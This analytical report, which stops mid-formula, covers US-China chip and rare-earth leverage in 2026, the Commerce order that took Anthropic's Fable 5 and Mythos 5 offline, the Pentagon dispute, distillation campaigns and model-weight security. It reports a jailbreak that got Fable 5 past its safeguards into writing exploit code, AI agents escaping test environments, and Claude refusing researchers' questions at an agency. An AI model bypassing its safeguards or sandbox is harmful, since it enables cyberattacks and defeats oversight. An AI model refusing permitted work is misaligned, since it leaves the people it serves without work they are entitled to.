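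x = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

If the US loss, L₁, is 30 and China's loss, L₂, is 10, the United States gives up 10. If the losses are equal, it gives up nothing, and China has little reason to impose restrictions. The paper also considers a public that tolerates some shortage before blaming its leaders. If US supplies fall from 100 to 70 and people blame the government for the whole loss, L₁ is 30. If they accept a 20% fall because they dislike giving in to coercion, L₁ is only 10, equal to L₂, and the United States concedes nothing. Emergency stockpiles would have a similar effect.

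US officials appear to have made such concessions. Patel and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called renewed Nvidia sales a condition for restarting Chinese rare-earth shipments. If so, the threat of shortages helped bring the H20 back to China. But Lutnick also wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and Nvidia was lobbying for the same decision, so China's retaliation may not have been decisive. The administration has also been reluctant to blacklist more than 100 companies, another sign of restraint.

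The US government still tightened some controls during the truce. BIS restricted remote access to chips on 16 November 2026 and blacklisted Megaspeed a week later. A UBS analyst, quoted by Freedom Bunker, said Beijing had warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead with limits on overseas data centres. Yet China extended its suspension of the gallium ban the day after the Megaspeed listing. Both governments seem willing to take limited measures while holding back the most damaging ones.

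Mutual dependence can prolong a partial restriction while preventing a complete one. If the United States sells China older chips but withholds the best, and China licenses most rare-earth exports but not those for weapons, each side has something to lose by going further. China's ability to retaliate may make an American promise to keep selling chips more believable. But China has so far been unwilling to rely on American chips, as it has held back deliveries of the H200 and kept supporting domestic chips.

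The balance is also temporary, because each government is trying to end its own dependence while preserving the other's. If the United States builds enough refineries first, it can tighten chip controls at less risk. If China solves its memory shortage first, it will have less to lose from those controls and can use rare earths to demand something else. Either government might also carry out a threat early if it expects the threat to become less effective. Going by the forecasts of Blablová and Rahman and of Freedom Bunker, both dependencies should last until about 2030, but the truce runs for only two months at a time.

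## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

People can smuggle chips and minerals across borders, but users of a hosted model depend on its owner for access. If the owner is American, the US government can cut off that access with an order to that one company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied the same day, but it cut off Americans as well. Anthropic says weaker models could already do what had worried officials.

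### From launch to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that could help with a cyberattack.

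Anthropic's statements and press reports of letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agree on the main dates:

- On 9 June, Anthropic released both models.
- On 12 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every user.
- On 15 June, the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.
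- On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence.
- On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.
- On 1 July, Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

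This was far quicker than anything BIS has done with chips. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after the Commerce Department began investigating the company. Anthropic was subject to US prosecution, and its customers had no copies of the models to hide. The order would have achieved much less against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### The report from Amazon

Anthropic says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which rents Anthropic much of its compute. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. CNN also reported that Amazon was the "trusted partner" the government had mentioned (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

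The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. By Gold's account, the government said the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says it exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos 5 apart. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities. Those models included its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited the one flaw.

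If that is right, the order withheld only what a foreign attacker could get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its models back online. The tests also covered only the flaws described in Amazon's report. An open-weight model may match Fable 5 on those and still be far behind Mythos 5 on harder ones, as Anthropic's own claims for Mythos 5 imply.

### The government's reasons

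Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order at a congressional hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He credited such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. The government has not published an assessment that outsiders could use to check Anthropic's account. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

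There is a reasonable case for acting before the facts were clear. Only safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and the company had warned that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Officials can restore access to a model within a few weeks, but they can't undo a cyberattack. If a serious jailbreak would do a hundred times as much harm as a suspension, suspending the model is worthwhile when the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 1%. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration.

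This reasoning supports a short suspension for everyone better than it supports a ban on foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. A ban based on nationality makes more sense if the main worry is foreign intelligence services. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* mentions that officials were concerned about military intelligence users in China and Russia, but the order covered citizens of every other country, including allies.

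The law firm Steptoe collected objections from outside experts. Chris McGuire, who later criticised the Megaspeed listing as too weak, called the restriction on foreign nationals inside the United States "just absurd". A group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

### Why a ban on foreigners reached Americans

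CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic says it switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

Checking nationality is harder than checking location. Under the export rules, a "foreign person" is broadly someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States. An internet address in California doesn't distinguish an American from a visiting student, and an American abroad may look like a foreigner. A foreign passport doesn't prove that someone is a foreign person, because the holder may be a permanent resident. Business customers would have to work out which of their own staff were foreign persons, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies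 to consider whether they needed controls to do so.

Even a good check would have let many foreign nationals through. If 10 million tried to use Fable 5 and the check stopped 99% of them, 100,000 would still get access, and each case could be a violation. A company facing criminal charges would be safer shutting everyone out. Anthropic claims it had no better option, but with several weeks' notice it might have been able to keep serving customers whose status it had confirmed.

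Lutnick's letter of 26 June avoided the problem by approving a list of organisations instead of individuals. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use Mythos 5 too. A developer can easily tell which organisation an account belongs to, so this restriction was much easier to enforce. It also gave the government more say over who used the model, because Lutnick could change the list "at any time" and any organisation not on it remained cut off.

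### Was access an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler said such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That makes them quick to issue, but fewer people can object beforehand.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the law allowed the order. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But users of a hosted model never see its weights or program, so they resemble customers of cloud computing, which BIS had long treated as a service. The administration had also dropped the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which might have given the order a firmer legal basis.

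The government could reply that access is equivalent to a transfer because it makes distillation possible. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes work out ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic also disagreed with the order, but complied without waiting for a judge to rule on its legality. A threat of prosecution can therefore give the government control for a few weeks even if its legal argument is weak.

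### What Anthropic promised

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, so customers got back a slightly less useful product. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

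The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. Anthropic's own technical staff will help.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share its reports on threats before it publishes them.
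- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of compute for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Lutnick's summary in his letter of 30 June was broader. Reuters quotes him as saying Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models". He did not say whether the government could veto a release. Some of this cooperation was not new, since Anthropic had already worked with officials on testing for nearly two years.

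The threat behind these promises remains. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may show models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, though no order was published. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". The government thus gained more from showing that it could shut a model down than from the shutdown itself, which lasted less than three weeks.

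Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained at the hearing that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Officials who can act by private letter could stop a dangerous model quickly, but they could also use that power against a company they dislike.

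### Customers and foreign governments

The shutdown gave Anthropic's customers a reason to look for alternatives. Steptoe advised firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model. Suppose a firm expects a 10% chance each year of another 18-day shutdown, and would lose $50,000 a day. Its expected loss is $90,000 a year, so a backup is worth buying if it costs less than that. Another American model protects the firm against an order aimed only at Anthropic, but not against a wider restriction on foreigners. A foreign customer worried about a wider restriction needs a model from another country or an open-weight model on hardware the US government can't switch off.

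Axios reports that the loss of the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities and created uncertainty among them. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that other countries now have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive partners. This is a prediction, and the article names no government that has changed its plans. There is equally little evidence that customers left. Customers can sign up with another provider within a few weeks, but developing a frontier model takes far longer, so any effect on foreign governments would take years to appear.

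### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In June the government stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had tried to limit the government's own use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms permitted offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

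In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining limits but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier it considers a security danger. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors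 from doing business with the company. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

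| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Blocked the government's measures while the case continued |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Found the measures unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld the exclusion of Claude, 2 to 1 |

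In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after it had taken two of the three measures. The memorandum relied on a claim, since dropped by the government, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the model was on military systems. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he labelled it a danger. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

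The appeals court applied a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The judges found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought this law also required a malicious motive.

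The refusals at the agency are weaker evidence than they sound. According to Lin's order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon's broader argument doesn't depend on this incident. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a military can't base its plans on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential product. The same concern leads foreign buyers to avoid chips that Washington could switch off.

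Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

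Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms but couldn't make the Pentagon accept its own. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. As long as one of them offers a comparable model without limits, a company that refuses loses a customer and does little to prevent the uses it objects to. Its refusal would matter more if no rival model were good enough, but the government would then have a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead of using the Act, so the dispute did not test whether the government can force a developer to supply a model on terms it has rejected.

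## How AI companies try to keep their models to themselves

A company that owns a frontier model can refuse customers, although a government can overrule its choices, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Unlike a state, the company can't seize goods or send anyone to prison, so it relies on checking accounts, cancelling contracts and guarding files. Rivals try to match its models by learning from their answers, hiring the people who built them, or doing similar research themselves.

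### Choosing the customers

Anthropic bars the use of Claude in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). In September 2025 it extended the ban to any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell. Until then, a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore, much as it could rent restricted chips there. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

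Ownership rules are hard to enforce when users buy access through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes services that sell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed traffic from AI laboratories with traffic from ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the operators opened another.

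A company can check its customers more thoroughly if it has only a few. Anthropic took this approach with its Mythos models, which it offered to the partners in Project Glasswing. Limiting access costs the company sales, but rivals without access can't easily learn from the model's answers.

Companies can also drop a customer who becomes a competitor. After SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor, the maker of a programming tool, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. The harm to the customer depends on how easily it can switch suppliers. If it spends 30% of its model budget with the supplier it loses, and the elasticity of substitution between suppliers is 5, its costs rise by about 9%. Other customers may also rely less on a supplier that has shown it will drop people.

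### How distillation works

A developer that distils a strong model (the teacher) into a weaker one (the student) goes through five steps:

1. The developer collects many tasks of the kind it wants the student to do better, such as finding errors in programs.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It throws out bad answers. For programming tasks, it can run the code and keep only what works.
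4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers.
5. It tests the student on new tasks and collects more answers where the student is still weak.

The fourth step works word by word. Given the text so far, the student assigns a probability to every possible next word. If p is the probability it gave to the word the teacher actually used, its error is

error = −ln p

A student that gives the word the teacher chose a 10% chance has an error of 2.30. If training raises that chance to 50%, the error falls to 0.69. An algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error over billions of words.

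In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from all the probabilities the teacher model assigned, including those for words it did not output. These probabilities carry more information than the output words alone, but a rival with hosted access generally sees only the output words. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the term "distillation" inaccurate for training on collected answers, although most people in the industry use it that way.

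The teacher can also grade the student's attempts in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. A strong model can do this grading cheaply. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way.

Developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. Most leading companies with closed models forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing ones, as Liu (2026) explains in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*

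### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed nearly four-fifths of the messages to MiniMax.

| Laboratory | Alleged exchanges | What it allegedly wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and rewording of politically sensitive replies |
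| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, and image analysis |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses and other technical records. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before the campaign ended. MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

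In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. In June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September.

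China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a statement in which a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude* reports that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, said Anthropic was itself guilty of taking other people's data for training.

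These replies mostly defend the technique and attack the accusers' motives, without explaining the accounts. But no outsider has published a check of Anthropic's attribution, and the company has an interest in the result because it competes with these laboratories and supports chip controls. It argues that the laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that the controls therefore work better than they seem to. The account records could support a claim that the laboratories used Claude, but not an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it.

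### How much ability distillation transfers

Epoch AI examined the second question with public data. DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller Qwen models published by Alibaba. The table shows their scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each word.

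| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored about nine-tenths as high as its teacher on the competition, while the smallest scored little more than a third as high. Even the smallest did fairly well on the easier MATH problems. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more than one that wants a model as good as the teacher at everything. The scores include whatever the Qwen models could already do, so they overstate what the students learned from the teacher.

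Epoch AI guesses that, across a wider range of skills, distillation lets a developer reach a similar level with several times less compute. It calls the evidence patchy, and some of its examples measure savings in data or model size instead of compute. Even so, the saving is probably smaller than Anthropic's lead in compute over MiniMax. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. If distillation let MiniMax do three times as much with each unit of compute, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a little over threefold.

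Training one model to imitate another takes surprisingly few answers. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, which works out at about 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were the same length, its alleged campaign yielded only about 1.2 billion tokens, so its aims were probably narrower than copying Claude as a whole.

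The answers are also cheap. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. Even if Anthropic's account checks raised that tenfold, to $15 million, it would still be small compared with the hundreds of millions it takes to develop a leading model from scratch. Anthropic is therefore trying to make its answers less useful for training without making them worse for honest customers. It hasn't said how well this works.

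Distillation has limits that training on more answers won't remove. Student models may do well on popular tests but badly on tasks that need broad knowledge. To reason well in many settings, a model usually also has to learn from its own attempts, which requires compute and training environments. Moonshot seems to have both. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, judged that distillation played at most a relatively small part in Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026. That is one researcher's inference from the quality of the model, but it fits Epoch AI's estimate better than Anthropic's claim does. If the inference and the estimate are both right, a company that prevented all distillation of its models would slow its rivals but not stop them.

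### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights avoids these limits. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND defined its five security levels by the kind of attacker a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Assumed size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
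| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024, RAND thought that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies. The fourth level matters so much because the attacks it is meant to stop can be worth the money. If a model would cost $500 million to develop, spending $10 million on an attempt to steal it pays whenever the chance of success exceeds 2%.

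If the anonymous sources who placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third level in 2026 are right, a state could thus profitably steal from either company. Outsiders can't confirm the rating, since companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got out of their developers' test environments, which also suggests that internal controls are weaker than the companies intended.

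One defence relies on the large size of a model's weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If a model has 2 trillion parameters of one byte each, and no more than one megabyte can leave per second, copying the model takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit protects the weights only where the company controls the network, and it has to allow enough traffic for the model to answer customers.

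### Employees with access and employees who leave

The more people who can reach the weights, the likelier it is that one of them is disloyal. If n people have access and each has an independent chance p of trying to steal the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 people have access to a model's weights and each has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 9.5% a year. Cutting the number of people to 50 lowers it to 0.5%. A company can also require two people to approve any access, so that a thief needs an accomplice. Anthropic adopted such a rule along with its limit on outgoing data. These measures slow down researchers, who need the weights for their work, and a company racing its rivals may be reluctant to adopt them.

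Employees have taken valuable secrets before. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential designs for Google's AI chips and data centres, but no model weights, while working secretly with Chinese companies. Google found out only after he had been copying files for months.

Most knowledge leaves a company legally, when people change jobs. Companies can forbid former employees to take documents, but California law makes it very hard to stop them from joining a competitor. Epoch AI notes that even outsiders can reconstruct a great deal from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, other laboratories knew the method worked and could avoid trying many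 that didn't. Several released similar models within months, some with several times less training compute.

Large companies can slow this loss by paying people to stay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leading companies also benefit when researchers move, because they hire from smaller laboratories and universities. Epoch AI doubts that copying research is enough for weaker developers to overcome a tenfold gap in compute.

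### How long exclusivity lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how soon a capability gets beyond any company's control. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the release dates of open and closed models with similar scores. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025 it had estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points.

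The figures in months and points measure different things. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. The first closed model in Epoch AI's table to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. Moonshot had reached the level Google was at in November, but it was still 6.6 points behind the frontier.

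scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present position). Published lags are nearly always backward-looking. OpenAI took eight and a half months to advance by 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If open-weight developers advance at the same speed, they need about that long to make up an 8-point gap, even though the published lag is only four months.

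Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones seems longer in cybersecurity than on average, and the cybersecurity lag matters more to anyone worried about misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks. Later estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are at the upper end of this four-to-seven-month range.

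| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in most of 2025, so by its tests the lag has shrunk. Epoch AI's later figure is for a newer model, GLM-5.3, on different tests, so it doesn't prove that the lag has grown again. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest American models.

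Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with those on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. It concluded that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise Epoch AI's general figure from four months to nearly eight. The private results are also flawed, because the companies that host open models for testers sometimes run them badly.

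In May 2026, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that only ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in important tests. But those tests mostly measure abilities other than cyber. Epoch AI's October estimate of a Chinese model's cyber capabilities falls within Amodei's range.

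Competitors threaten a leading AI company's income before their models match its own at every task. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year. Lower prices add to the threat. In AISI's simulated attacks, a run that cost about $85 with Anthropic's models cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

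Customers who lose access can also turn to open-weight models. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards systems nobody monitors. Most of his evidence concerns chip smuggling and the unauthorised use of chatbots at work, so it supports the argument only indirectly. But the alternatives do exist. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of new models from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. An American company that keeps its weights closed therefore leaves the supply of open models largely to others.

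### Changes of leader

Rivals with closed models catch up even faster. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores to show which company had the best publicly available model, starting in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3.

| Model that took the lead | Company | Release date | Score | Days until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 84 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 29 |
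| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | Still ahead in May 2026 |

The lead changed hands six times in less than eleven months, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Many of these leads were too small to mean much. Grok 4, for example, beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, while the margin of error on each score is several points. A safer conclusion is that no company was clearly ahead for long. OpenAI kept regaining first place, so it may have usually been the best by a narrow margin.

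### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some economists and lawyers expect this competition to end. An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. If C is the cost of producing a quantity, and two companies would split the quantity Q into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Training a model is a large one-time cost, while answering each question costs little. If two companies serve the same customers, the industry pays for training twice. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the size of this waste matters more than its existence. It uses figures of about $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it, and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, a second company would raise the industry's total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, or by 17%.

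The same figures give the number of companies that the market could support. Let R be total revenue, V the total cost of running models and F the cost of training one. If n equal companies divide the market at current prices, each covers its costs as long as

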